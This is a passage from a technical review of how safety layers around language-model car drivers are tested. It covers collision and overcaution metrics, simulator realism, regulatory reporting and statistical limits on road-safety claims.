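The bias can't explain the shorter distance driven with traffic rules. In the lightest traffic, DiLu completed 28 runs and averaged 116.5 m. Even if SANDRA with set-based prediction and traffic rules had not moved in the two runs DiLu didn't complete, it would have averaged only 91.7 m in the other 28. That is 21% less than DiLu, so the rules made the car slower.

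A fairer collision rate counts the distance from every run, including those that ended in a crash. In the densest four-lane traffic, DiLu's failed runs lasted about 1.2 seconds on average, so at 30 m/s they added at most about 36 m each on average. DiLu covered no more than about 2.0 km in total and had 14 collisions, or roughly 7 per kilometre. SANDRA with set-based prediction covered 2.7 km without a collision. It drove farther than DiLu in this traffic because crashes cut DiLu's runs short.

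The short runs may also make the layer look more intrusive than it would be on a longer drive. Most runs began too close to the car ahead, so the car often spent the first few steps braking in an emergency. Braking for a quarter of a 6-second run takes about 1.5 seconds. If the car needed to brake only once, at the start, that would be 5% of a 30-second run. Longer runs might contain new reasons to brake, though, and Lin and colleagues did not test them.

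### Smooth averages can hide hard braking

With set-based prediction, SANDRA drove almost as far as DiLu but braked abruptly without justification much more often. In the lightest traffic, it broke the rule against such braking in 13.8 of 30 steps (46%), compared with 3.3 of 27.7 steps (12%) for DiLu. SANDRA presumably had to regain speed between these episodes to cover that distance. Lin and colleagues attribute the extra braking to the larger gaps that set-based prediction maintains.

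Fail-safe actions made up only 3.8% of the steps and count as justified under the rule, so most of the abrupt braking must have come from ordinary "slower" commands, which the fail-safe rate doesn't include.

When the traffic rules are added, violations of the braking rule fall from 13.8 steps to 4.7, but much of this improvement may come from how the rule classifies braking. The rule excuses all fail-safe actions, which rise from about 1 step per run to nearly 8. If every fail-safe action involved abrupt braking, total abrupt braking would fall only from about 15 steps to between 12 and 13, and passengers would feel little difference.

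### Measures that expose overcaution

No single measure covers all of these effects. A useful test would report several measures and state the threshold for counting an event under each one.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | All collisions divided by all distance, including runs that end in a crash | Other traffic pulling away from a slow car |
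| Progress | Distance covered, or share of the route completed, in a fixed time | Jerky driving |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps in which the layer changes the action | Whether the change was necessary |
| Needless interventions | Interventions after which the car would have been safe anyway | Precautions that were sensible but happened not to matter |
| Hard braking | Braking above a set limit, per kilometre | A car that crawls without braking |
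| Being struck from behind | Collisions in which another vehicle hits the rear of the ego vehicle, per kilometre | Simulated drivers who react better than real ones |

Collisions per kilometre should be reported alongside progress, because the collision rate is undefined for a car that never moves and unreliable for one that barely moves. Neither measures how much traffic the car encountered, so reports on motorway tests should also give the number of other vehicles that came within, say, 50 m. That number would have shown directly how much Gemma's slow driving had reduced the traffic around it.

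Needless interventions are harder to count, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. In a simulator, however, researchers can save the state of the traffic when the layer intervenes and rerun the scene from that point many times with the layer switched off. If the car crashes in 5 of 100 reruns, the intervention had about a 5% chance of preventing a collision. That could justify slowing slightly, but an emergency stop on a busy motorway might create more danger than it removes.

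Hard braking can cause a collision with the vehicle behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the gap between them shrinks by at most 6 m. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by 38 m, so a driver following at 30 m would hit it. The layer might then have prevented one collision but caused another, and a study that counts only collisions where the ego vehicle is at fault could miss the second.

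The best summary is a plot of collisions against average speed as the layer's threshold varies. For a check on time to collision, researchers could run the same starting situations with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds and draw a curve through the four results. If a cautious layer and a permissive one lie on the same curve, neither is better designed, and their designers have only chosen different trade-offs between speed and collisions. A better layer has fewer collisions at the same average speed.

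The plot should include a second curve for the same language model without the layer, driving under progressively lower speed limits. If the two curves coincide, the layer does no more than a lower speed limit would. Lin and colleagues did not test this. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* comes closest, since it plots success against speed for all its drivers. In that plot, the language models driving alone did poorly on the standard motorway, because for each of them some network was both faster and safer.

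### What a stopped car can cost

In simulation, stopping a car usually only reduces its progress, but on a real road a stationary car can put other people in danger. On July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services (NHTSA, 2026). According to the letter, cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

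NHTSA rejected the argument that the failures were rare edge cases and called them a "functional insufficiency". It told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and planned meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. As of mid-July, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the agency had not opened a formal safety investigation, and it was unclear what penalties companies might face.

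A stopped car can block emergency responders without hitting anything, so a collision rate could count its trip as safe. Axios (2026) reported that a Waymo robotaxi picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. In June, a police officer had to move another Waymo car that was blocking the road to a gas explosion at an apartment building, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

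The letter omits the number of incidents, the miles driven and the reason each car stopped, so it isn't evidence that safety layers caused the stops or that language models were involved. Driving into an emergency scene is the opposite problem from stopping too readily. The blocked roads still matter for any layer whose fail-safe action is to stop the car in its lane and wait.

California has begun collecting some of the missing measures. Under rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, companies that test driverless cars there must report braking events, immobilizations and miles travelled along with collisions. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, set August 26 as the start of monthly reporting. Researchers can use the mileage to turn the counts into rates. The memo does not list braking events among the reports required of companies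 that have moved from testing to commercial deployment.

The new reports partly replace counts of disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that those counts included routine and precautionary cases and provided no meaningful safety insight. An intervention rate has the same weakness if it mixes necessary and needless interventions.

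The replacement also has gaps. The department dropped a proposal to make companies explain the causes of each braking event when they apply to change a driverless testing permit. The data can therefore show that one fleet brakes hard more often than another, but not whether the braking was justified. The definition of an immobilization refers to manual intervention, such as a person driving the car away, so a car that pauses for a minute and then continues by itself may not count.

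California's rules also let emergency officials order driverless fleets out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. A car that has stopped in its lane because no proposed action passed the check cannot comply by staying there, so its fail-safe plan needs a second stage in which the software or a remote operator finds a safe way to move it out of the road.

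## How far the results depend on the simulator

Most collision figures for language-model drivers come from simulators, where driving is easier than on a real road. Some of this advantage cancels out when the same car is tested with and without the safety layer, because it has the advantage both times. But the layer depends more than the model does on exact measurements, predictable traffic and time to compute, all of which simulators provide automatically. Some tests are even further from real driving, because they score the model's answers without letting it drive.

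### Missed objects and phantom ones

A correct safety rule can still fail because it applies only to the objects the software has listed. In highway-env, that list is complete, and every position and speed on it is exact. A real car must build the list from camera, radar or laser data. If its software misses a broken-down car, a minimum-distance rule measures the gap to the next vehicle beyond it and lets the model accelerate. If the software detects an object that isn't there, the same rule makes the car brake hard on an empty road.

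Driving systems miss more cars at greater distances. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) put cars on a collision course into photorealistic street scenes and tested whether two neural driving systems, SparseDrive and UniAD, detected them. In unobstructed views, SparseDrive detected the car 99.5% of the time at 5 to 15 m and 71.8% at 25 to 35 m. UniAD's rates were 98.0% and 65.0%. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop. If its software first detects a stationary car at 30 m, a good rule can still stop it in time, but at 15 m no rule can prevent the crash by braking alone.

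A single missed detection does little harm, because the software processes several views a second. If the detector failed at random in 30% of views, it would fail in five in a row only about once in 400 times. Real misses probably cluster, though, because low sun or an unusual vehicle shape can make the detector fail in every view.

Small measurement errors can also change whether the safety layer intervenes. If the car ahead is 9 m away and the ego vehicle is closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds, so a layer with a 2-second limit overrides the model. If the software overestimates the other car's speed by 1 m/s, it calculates 2.25 seconds and the layer doesn't intervene.

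In the dual-process test in CARLA, the network detected the other vehicles' positions and headings. Janssen and colleagues took the rest from the simulator, including each vehicle's speed and lane, the road map, and whether a vehicle was an ambulance. Half of their 160 scenarios involved an ambulance, but none tested the rule about giving way to emergency vehicles when the software had mistaken an ambulance for a van.

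GuardAD had to recognise objects in images, and Zhang and colleagues warn that recognition errors can carry through to its corrections. A mixed category that includes such errors made up 47% of the predicted accidents that remained with GuardAD, compared with 37% without it.

Researchers can measure this weakness in highway-env or CARLA by deliberately corrupting the list. The simulator still uses the true positions to calculate movement and collisions, while the driver receives the corrupted version.

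| Error | How to add it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Remove one vehicle from the list for a second or more | The layer approves a dangerous action |
| Phantom object | Add a vehicle that does not exist | The car brakes needlessly |
| Noise | Add random errors to positions and speeds | Decisions near a limit go either way |
| Delay | Supply positions from 0.3 seconds ago | At 25 m/s, the gap to a stationary car looks 7.5 m too large |

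The language model and the layer should receive the same faulty scene data if they would share sensors in a real car. If the test adds errors only to the model's scene description, the layer can correct mistakes that it would otherwise share. Running the same seeds with the layer on and off, at increasing error levels, would show when the layer stops helping. Lin and colleagues report no closed-loop results of this kind for SANDRA.

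Such a test would also show how much guarding against phantoms delays the car's reaction to real objects. At five decisions per second, a phantom in 1% of steps means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average. Designers can require an object to appear in three consecutive steps before the layer reacts, but the car then reacts to real objects 0.4 seconds later, after travelling another 10 m at 25 m/s.

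### Traffic that brakes politely

The other cars in highway-env follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula from traffic research. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the speed $v_0$ that its driver would like to reach, and the gap $g$ to the car ahead:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the car's maximum acceleration, and $g^*$ is the gap its driver wants. This gap grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in on the car ahead. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, and the car speeds up to $v_0$. As the actual gap shrinks, the last term grows and the car brakes.

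The formula has no reaction time and its drivers are never distracted, which helps any layer that brakes hard. In the earlier example of hard braking at 25 m/s, a human driver behind who took 1 second to react needed a gap of 38 m, while a simulated driver who brakes at once needs only 13 m. SANDRA used its strengthened brake in about a quarter of all steps when it enforced traffic rules. With human drivers behind, some of those steps might have caused collisions that highway-env could not show.

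By default, simulated drivers also change lanes only if the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake hard, so they seldom cut in front of the ego vehicle.

Polite traffic can also hide a layer's benefits. SANDRA's set-based check allows for cars ahead braking at up to 12 m/s², but drivers who follow the formula will rarely brake that hard. A test in such traffic therefore shows how much distance is lost to the precaution better than it shows how many collisions the precaution could prevent. The simpler check, which assumes that other cars keep their speed, looks better than it would among drivers who brake without warning.

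The traffic in the dual-process test was more dangerous, since a vehicle ran a red light in every scenario, but it was still easy to predict. Janssen and colleagues gave that vehicle one preset speed per scenario, from 35 to 55 km/h. Their software predicts that vehicles will keep their speed and steering angle, so its prediction was probably almost exact. A real driver who notices the red light too late may brake or swerve in the middle of the junction.

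A more demanding test would keep the same seeds but replace some of the simulated drivers with ones that react a second late, brake hard for no visible reason, or cut in. Researchers would then need to count collisions from behind separately.

### A simulator that waits

Highway-env pauses the traffic while the language model computes. Lin and colleagues timed each part of SANDRA on a desktop computer, with GPT-4o in the cloud and a small Qwen3 language model running locally.

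| Step | Average time | Distance covered at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o chooses its options | 5.56 s | 139 m |
| Qwen3 chooses its options | 0.67 s | 17 m |
| The safety check tests an answer | 0.033 s | 0.8 m |

SANDRA's timing test used recorded scenes. If GPT-4o took as long per decision in the closed-loop runs, it needed about 167 seconds to make the 30 decisions in 6 seconds of driving, and the simulator waited for it. If the traffic had kept moving while it decided, GPT-4o would have finished its first decision just before the end of the run.

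The safety check is fast enough that it could run six times within one 0.2-second step, so it can test a late answer against the latest positions of the other cars. But the set-based check looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, so an approved action would run out of verified time about 4 seconds before GPT-4o's next answer arrived. SANDRA would then switch to its fail-safe plan. The collision rate might stay low without the pauses, but the car would be following that plan most of the time.

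Qwen3 answers within the 1.6 seconds, although the car would have to hold each action more than three times as long as it did in the tests. Further training may make a small model good enough. After Lin and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Qwen3 on recorded German motorway traffic, each model's first choice passed the safety check in more than 99% of recorded urban scenes. However, the paper lists Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters in the training description but 0.8 billion in the speed results, so the accurate one and the fast one may be different models.

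Safety layers without a language model can also depend on the simulator waiting for their calculations. In the dual-process test, calculating the risks and the escape path took so long that the simulation ran slower than real time. The car always received its escape path in time, which might not happen on a real road.

Researchers can correct for this by delaying each simulated action by the time it took to compute. They should use the individual times instead of the average, because one very slow answer can cause a crash. Lin and colleagues' plot of computing times leaves out outliers and runs of more than 30 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s would travel more than 750 m.

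Without such a correction, a much faster model may show no benefit from its speed. Li and colleagues tested FlashDrive, their accelerated driving model, on 100 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that NVIDIA builds from real recordings. The collision rate was 0.15 with the faster version and 0.19 with the original. This difference of about four collisions could easily be chance, so the result mainly suggests that the acceleration did no great harm. NVIDIA says AlpaSim can add artificial delay, which would allow a direct test of whether faster answers prevent collisions.

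### Scoring answers without driving

Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea (2025), in *SafePath*, relied mainly on an open-loop test. Their system, also called SafePath, puts a statistical filter over a language model's proposed paths and works in three stages:

1. A version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on driving data proposes several paths.
2. A second GPT-3.5 treats them as a multiple-choice question and gives each a probability. The software removes the paths whose probability is below a threshold.
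3. If the remaining paths are similar, the software takes the one with the fewest predicted collisions. If they differ too much, a human takes over.

The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. The software takes 5,000 earlier cases in which the right path is known and finds the threshold that would have kept that path in a chosen share of them, such as 90%. If new scenes resemble the old ones, the filter should keep the right path about as often.

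On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, SafePath's collision rate was 0.13%, compared with 0.44% for GPT-Driver, an earlier language-model planner. Most of the improvement came from the third stage, which chooses the path with the fewest predicted collisions and reduced the rate to 0.20% without the filter. The filter accounted for the rest.

The guarantee behind these figures is limited. In this test the researchers set the share at 70% and adjusted the system so that it never called on a human. The guarantee also covers only whether a safe path survives the filter. Doula and colleagues extend it to the path the car takes, but the software could keep a safe path and choose a different one.

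The 0.13% is an average for planned paths of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, which the software compares with the recorded positions of other road users, so it is also not a collision rate for trips. For the 3-second paths, the rate is 0.24%. If each 3-second plan carried that risk independently, a ten-minute drive made up of 200 plans would have a 38% chance of at least one collision. This is not a forecast, because a real car would revise each plan before completing it, but it shows how a low open-loop rate can still be too high. The test may also understate the risk, because each case begins where a human driver had put the car and the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

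Doula and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in highway-env, in which SafePath had a success rate of 98% and GPT-Driver 73%. This is better evidence, but the test had only 10 sequences of 100 frames each. SafePath lasted the full 100 frames on average, so it apparently never crashed. Ten runs without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26% per run.

GuardAD's predicted accident rates are one step further from actual driving, and they depend on which language model judges the answers. For DriveLM, the predicted rate fell by 28.5 percentage points when GPT-4o was the judge and by 48.5 when Qwen-3 was. GPT-4o also writes GuardAD's corrections, so it could favour answers that repeat its own wording, but the larger drop with Qwen-3 makes that an unlikely explanation for the DriveLM result. Both judges assess only words, however, and an answer such as "slow down" does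 not specify how hard the car brakes or whether it stops in time.

The trials with a physical vehicle are weaker evidence for GuardAD than they sound, because the pedestrian who ran into the road existed only in the CARLA simulator. An experienced driver operated the vehicle in a laboratory while it was connected to CARLA, and Zhang and colleagues tested the models only on recordings of these drives.

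The human's collision rate (35%) therefore measures something different from DriveLM's (65%, or 40% with GuardAD). The human had to stop the car, whereas a model only had to output a stop command within the 2.5-second window. DriveLM with GuardAD takes 1.77 seconds on average to answer. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the image that prompts the command arrives 2.5 seconds before impact, that leaves 0.73 seconds for braking. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 20 km/h, but the trial would count as a success. The recordings also show the approach that the human chose, including any early braking, and a model in control might have arrived faster. The trials are evidence that GuardAD makes DriveLM output a stop command more often, but they can't show that a car with GuardAD comes close to a human driver's collision rate.

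### When open-loop gains disappear

Theocharous and colleagues measured the effect of one change in both kinds of test. They gave UniAD and SparseDrive extra training on 100 generated scenes in which another car was on a collision course, each paired with a path that avoided the collision. Neither system uses a language model, and the change was extra training rather than a safety layer, but the question of how to score the result is the same.

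| System | Open-loop distance from reference path | Open-loop collisions | Closed-loop collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD before | 16.77 m | 9.64% | 66.7% |
| UniAD after | 1.99 m | 3.63% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive before | 1.97 m | 10.82% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive after | 2.39 m | 7.69% | 28.2% |

UniAD gained much more from the training than SparseDrive on both open-loop measures, taken 3 seconds ahead. In closed-loop driving, UniAD barely improved, while SparseDrive's collision rate nearly halved even though its paths had moved further from the reference. UniAD's collisions with stationary cars fell from 33.1% of runs to 23.1%, but its frontal collisions rose from 90.2% to 94.0% and its side collisions from 76.8% to 78.4%.

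Each closed-loop rate comes from 2,000 runs, with 100 seeds for each of 20 scenario combinations. Even if all the runs were independent, UniAD's overall fall of 1.5 points could be due to chance. The two tests also used different scenes, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

One reason for such gaps is that a driving model can score well on recordings by continuing at its present speed, which is usually close to what the human did because most recorded driving is uneventful. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes an openly published driving model, explains that a model that does this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. In a recording, the human may already have begun to brake, so the model only has to continue a slowdown already reflected in its own speed, whereas in a closed-loop test it has to start braking itself.

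Better open-loop scores help predict closed-loop results, though not much for collisions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published rankings of neural planners tested both on recordings and in CARLA, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across eight planners, a combined open-loop score for safety, progress and comfort had a correlation of 0.90 with the CARLA ranking, but its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45. The planner with the best open-loop collision score came fifth in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the CARLA benchmark penalises slow driving and running out of time. The CARLA score combines progress with several kinds of fault, so these figures don't directly show how well open-loop tests predict collisions. With eight planners,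 0.45 is also compatible with no relation.

Open-loop tests are still useful for rejecting a layer that approves obviously dangerous paths, but showing that a layer prevents collisions requires a test in which the car can collide with something.

### Simulators built from real recordings

AlpaSim addresses part of this problem by turning recordings into scenes a model can drive in. Software reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions, then renders what the cameras would see from the ego vehicle's current position. The model therefore has to find other cars in realistic images, which highway-env does not require. NVIDIA released AlpaSim with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each. Separate programs handle the driving model, images, traffic, controls and physics, so researchers can replace one without changing the others.

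The reconstruction is reliable only near the original car's path. *Argus* (2026) explains that AlpaSim therefore limits the drive to within 4 m of that path. A typical motorway lane is a little over 3.5 m wide, so the ego vehicle has just enough room to change into the next lane, but a wider swerve would exceed the limit. A layer that prevents collisions mainly by braking is therefore easier to test in AlpaSim than one that steers around obstacles.

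Simulated traffic may also be less responsive than in highway-env. On one track of AlpaSim's 2026 challenge, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, according to *Lao Siji* (2026). If a safety layer makes the car drive 3 m/s slower than the original driver, a car recorded 20 m behind will run into it after about 7 seconds. Replayed traffic therefore makes even slightly slower driving look dangerous, whereas highway-env makes hard braking look safer than it is. If a layer reduces collisions in both, the result is less likely to depend on either assumption about how traffic responds.

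*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that reconstructed scenes agree with the road. It compared real drives with simulated versions of the same scenes, using 138 episodes at junctions and 75 on curves. The researchers measured the car's nearest distance to another vehicle and its distance from the centre of its lane. For both measures, the correlation between road and simulator was above 0.9, where 1 would mean that the simulated value predicts the real one perfectly. The paper calls the simulator internal, and NVIDIA, where most of the researchers work, says the simulated drives came from AlpaSim.

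A high correlation lets researchers use cheap simulated drives to sharpen an estimate from expensive real ones. With $n$ real drives that have simulated twins, $k$ extra simulated drives and a correlation of $\rho$, the share of the estimate's variance that they can remove is

$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

For distance at junctions, $\rho$ was 0.995 and $k$ was 781, so the formula gives a reduction of 84%. Luo and colleagues report 82.9%. They used 138 real episodes and would have needed 807 to get an equally precise estimate from road data alone.

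Agreement depends heavily on what researchers compare. In the same paper, open-loop and closed-loop versions of a time-to-collision measure had a correlation of only 0.43 at intersections, so even unlimited open-loop tests could remove no more than 18% of the variance. Simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.07 for a four-legged robot's ability to keep to a set speed, which made the simulator almost useless without further adjustment.

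The strong result for cars also has limits that matter for a safety layer. The same driving software produced the real and simulated drives, so the simulated car probably stayed close to the recorded path, where the images are most accurate. A layer that overrides the driver would take the car away from that path. Luo and colleagues did not compare collisions, and they warn that a method based on average performance may miss safety-critical problems. For example, a simulator could reproduce ordinary following distances accurately and still be wrong about the rare moments when a layer has to act.

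*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares how one driving system drove on a real road, in an ordinary simulator, and in a version with images reconstructed from recordings. The car's path was closer to the real one with the reconstructed images than in the ordinary simulator, but there were only three runs in each setting, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

Testing in several simulators is becoming easier. KE:SAI ran one model on six benchmarks without adjusting it for any of them, and in AlpaSim the model scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which has about 150 times as many parameters. Researchers could test a safety layer in the same way, by setting its rules and thresholds in highway-env and then running it unchanged in CARLA and AlpaSim. If the layer reduced collisions only in highway-env, the most likely explanation would be that it depends on exact positions, cooperative traffic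 or computing time that the simulator doesn't count.

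## What simulated results say about public roads

A simulated test can show that a safety layer stops particular mistakes, but it is much harder to estimate from such a test how often the same car would crash on a public road, because real crashes are rare and the tests are short.

### Nine minutes without a collision

With set-based prediction and no traffic rules in its check, SANDRA had no collisions in 90 runs. Each run lasted 6 seconds, so the whole record is nine minutes of driving. From the average distances that Lin and colleagues report for the three traffic settings, the car covered

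$$30 \times (113.6 + 88.6 + 86.4)\ \text{m} \approx 8.7\ \text{km}$$

or 5.4 miles. If collisions happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of having none in $d$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda d}$. Setting this to 5%, as in the earlier calculation for runs, gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$\lambda = \frac{3.0}{8.7\ \text{km}} \approx 0.35\ \text{collisions per km}$$

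That is about 560,000 collisions per million miles. If the three repeats of each starting layout added no information, the bound would be about three times as high.

In 2024, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, comparing its cars with human drivers in the same cities.

| Driver | Police-reported crashes per million miles | Crashes with any reported injury per million miles |
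|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4.68 | 2.80 |
| Waymo without a human driver | 2.1 | 0.6 |

In a follow-up covering 56.7 million miles, the same group found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than for human drivers. Waymo has since passed 200 million miles, so these studies cover only the earlier part of its record.

SANDRA's upper bound is roughly 120,000 times the human rate for police-reported crashes. This doesn't show that SANDRA is dangerous, because anyone who drove 5.4 miles without a crash would have the same bound. The two rates also measure different events, since the simulator records every contact and the police don't. Most of SANDRA's runs began too close to the car ahead, so its nine minutes contained far more emergencies than ordinary driving would.

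SANDRA would need about 640,000 simulated miles without a collision, or nearly 11 million of its short runs, to bring the upper bound on its collision rate down to the human rate. At GPT-4o's speed in the timing test, that would take one computer about 57 years. Many computers could share the work, but the result would apply to real roads only if the simulated miles resembled real ones.

### The RAND calculation

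Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so they require far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

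A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. At the more recent US rate, estimated at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, the required distance would be 250 million miles.

This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If the fatality rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

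In 2016, these distances seemed too long for a statistical demonstration to be practical. The largest driverless fleet has now driven close to the shortest of them, but the calculation applies only if the same system drives every mile. Companies change their software often, and a new language model may make different mistakes. As with the Simplex proof, evidence about an independent safety layer can remain valid after such a change, but companies must collect new evidence about the model's own choices.

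### What carries over and what doesn't

Failures in simulation are more likely than successes to carry over to public roads. If a layer approves a dangerous lane change when it has exact positions and unlimited time, there is little reason to expect it to do better with camera estimates and limited time. Even with the rules in Hybrid-Driving, 34 of 40 rounds in the densest traffic ended in a collision, which is good evidence that those rules would not be enough on a busy motorway.

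A proof such as the one for RSS applies to public roads only where its assumptions hold, so somebody has to measure how often they fail there. Simulation can show that a layer stops a particular kind of error, such as a lane change into a car alongside.

The percentage reduction in collisions is much less likely to carry over to public roads, because it depends partly on how badly the car drove without the layer. SafetyNet cut its network's collisions by 95%, but 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles remained, about 1,000 times the human rate for police-reported crashes. Some of those collisions would have been too slight to report, and others may have occurred because the surrounding traffic mostly followed its recorded paths. Even so, a large reduction from a very high rate can leave a rate that no road authority would accept.

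The percentage also depends on the situations researchers choose. Janssen and colleagues put a vehicle running a red light in every scenario, and GuardAD's main test used only videos of accidents. These choices are sensible because nothing happens during most hours of ordinary driving. But tests made up of dangerous scenes don't show how often each one occurs, or what the layer does the rest of the time.

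### Reweighting by frequency

To estimate a collision rate for the road, researchers have to combine the risk in each kind of situation with how often it occurs:

$$\text{collisions per km} = \sum_s f_s\, p_s$$

Here $f_s$ is the number of times situation $s$ occurs per kilometre, and $p_s$ is the chance that the car collides each time the situation occurs. Most published tests estimate $p_s$ for a few dangerous situations and leave out $f_s$.

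Suppose researchers test a safety layer in 1,000 simulated dangerous cut-ins, in which another car moves sharply into the gap ahead of the test car. The test car crashes in 200 of them without the layer and in 100 with it. The researchers also simulate 1,000 km of ordinary traffic and see no collisions with or without the layer. They report that the layer halves collisions.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens only once every 100,000 km, and the layer sometimes brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, causing more rear-end collisions. Over 10 million km, the totals could be as follows.

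| Situation | Collisions without the layer | Collisions with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous cut-ins | 20 | 10 |
| Ordinary traffic | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 30 |

The layer halves collisions in the test and raises them by 20% on the road. The researchers could not have noticed this increase, because 1,000 km of ordinary traffic would produce only 0.002 collisions on average, even with the layer on. Detecting it reliably would take almost 9 million km of such driving per version, according to the formula used earlier for the number of runs.

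The layer's effect on total collisions depends on how common the cut-ins are. If there were 150 per 10 million km instead of 100, the layer would not change the total. If there were 500, it would reduce collisions by a third, from 105 to 70.

Accounting for severity can reverse the conclusion again. If 10% of the cut-in collisions injure somebody, but only 2% of the collisions in ordinary traffic do, the layer reduces the expected number of collisions with injuries from 2.1 to 1.4 in the original example. It would then cause more collisions but fewer with injuries, and many people would consider it worth having. A simulator can't show this difference if it counts every collision equally, even though a crash at 20 m/s involves 100 times as much energy as one at 2 m/s.

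### Finding the missing numbers

Frequencies have to come from real traffic. Researchers can record traffic from cars, roadside cameras or drones and count the situations they plan to simulate. Rare situations require a lot of recorded traffic to estimate precisely. If researchers counted ten dangerous cut-ins in 1 million km, the true average could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 per million km. The break-even point in the example is 15, so even with this much data they could not tell whether the layer does more good than harm.

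Researchers can use a simulator to estimate the risk in each situation if they have compared that simulator with reality for the same kind of event. They can, for example, repeat some simulated emergencies with a real car on a test track and compare stopping distances, smallest gaps and impact speeds.

### SACA: emergency choices in a real car

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran physical tests of this kind on their system, SACA, which uses a language model to choose what a car should do when a crash is imminent. They installed it in a full-size electric car with computer-controlled steering, motor and brakes.

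To give the language model more time, the system starts preparing a response when the time to collision falls below 5.5 seconds. It predicts three ways the scene might develop and compares each with stored cases. If a stored case is at least 90% similar, the system prepares the same response. Between 70% and 90%, a rule-based check must approve the response first. Below 70%, a specially trained version of GPT-4o-mini chooses from eight options, including doing nothing, braking fully, swerving, and a controlled drift that turns the car sideways to protect the cabin.

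The car acts when 1.3 seconds remain. If the scene matches one of the predictions, the car carries out the prepared response. Otherwise it uses rule-based emergency braking or steering. This resembles the fourth view of the safety layer, because the slow model works out responses in advance and fast rules take over if none is ready. However, the model still chooses the manoeuvre.

The comparisons used no stored responses, so the model had to generate a new response each time. Zhao and colleagues tested a junction where a truck crossed from the left near a pedestrian, and a one-way road with obstacles. For safety, they replaced the moving truck with a stationary car, which the software treated as if it were approaching. Barriers represented other obstacles and vehicles. They repeated each case ten times, both when a crash threatened and when no action was necessary.

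Collision scores depended on impact energy and the risk of injury for the side of the car that was hit. Each needless braking or swerving manoeuvre added 0.5 to the score, and each needless drift added 1. Lower scores are better.

| Version | Junction, collision loss | Junction, needless action | One-way road, collision loss | One-way road, needless action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating experts | 2.36 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
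| Language model without special training | 1.85 | 0.27 | 1.06 | 0.20 |
| Trained model without risk and intention data | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Full system | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0 |

These tests had real tyres and brakes, real reply times, and scores that include both severity and false alarms, none of which highway-env can provide. At the junction, the risk and intention data barely changed the collision loss but greatly reduced needless manoeuvres, which a collision count would not have shown.

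The main weakness is that Zhao and colleagues counted only the trials in which the model answered within its limit of 4.2 seconds. Its average reply took 5.7 seconds at the junction and 5.3 on the one-way road. On a public road, the car would fall back on emergency braking or steering whenever the reply came late. Given these averages, that would probably happen often. The scores therefore describe the system only on its faster attempts. The number of trials counted is also unclear, because averages of 0.27 and 0.39 are impossible with exactly ten trials and penalties in steps of 0.5.

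The timing at the junction is also doubtful. At the stated speed of 14 m/s, an obstacle 55 m ahead is 3.9 seconds away, not 5.5. That would leave 2.6 seconds for a reply, but the fastest recorded reply took 3.7 seconds.

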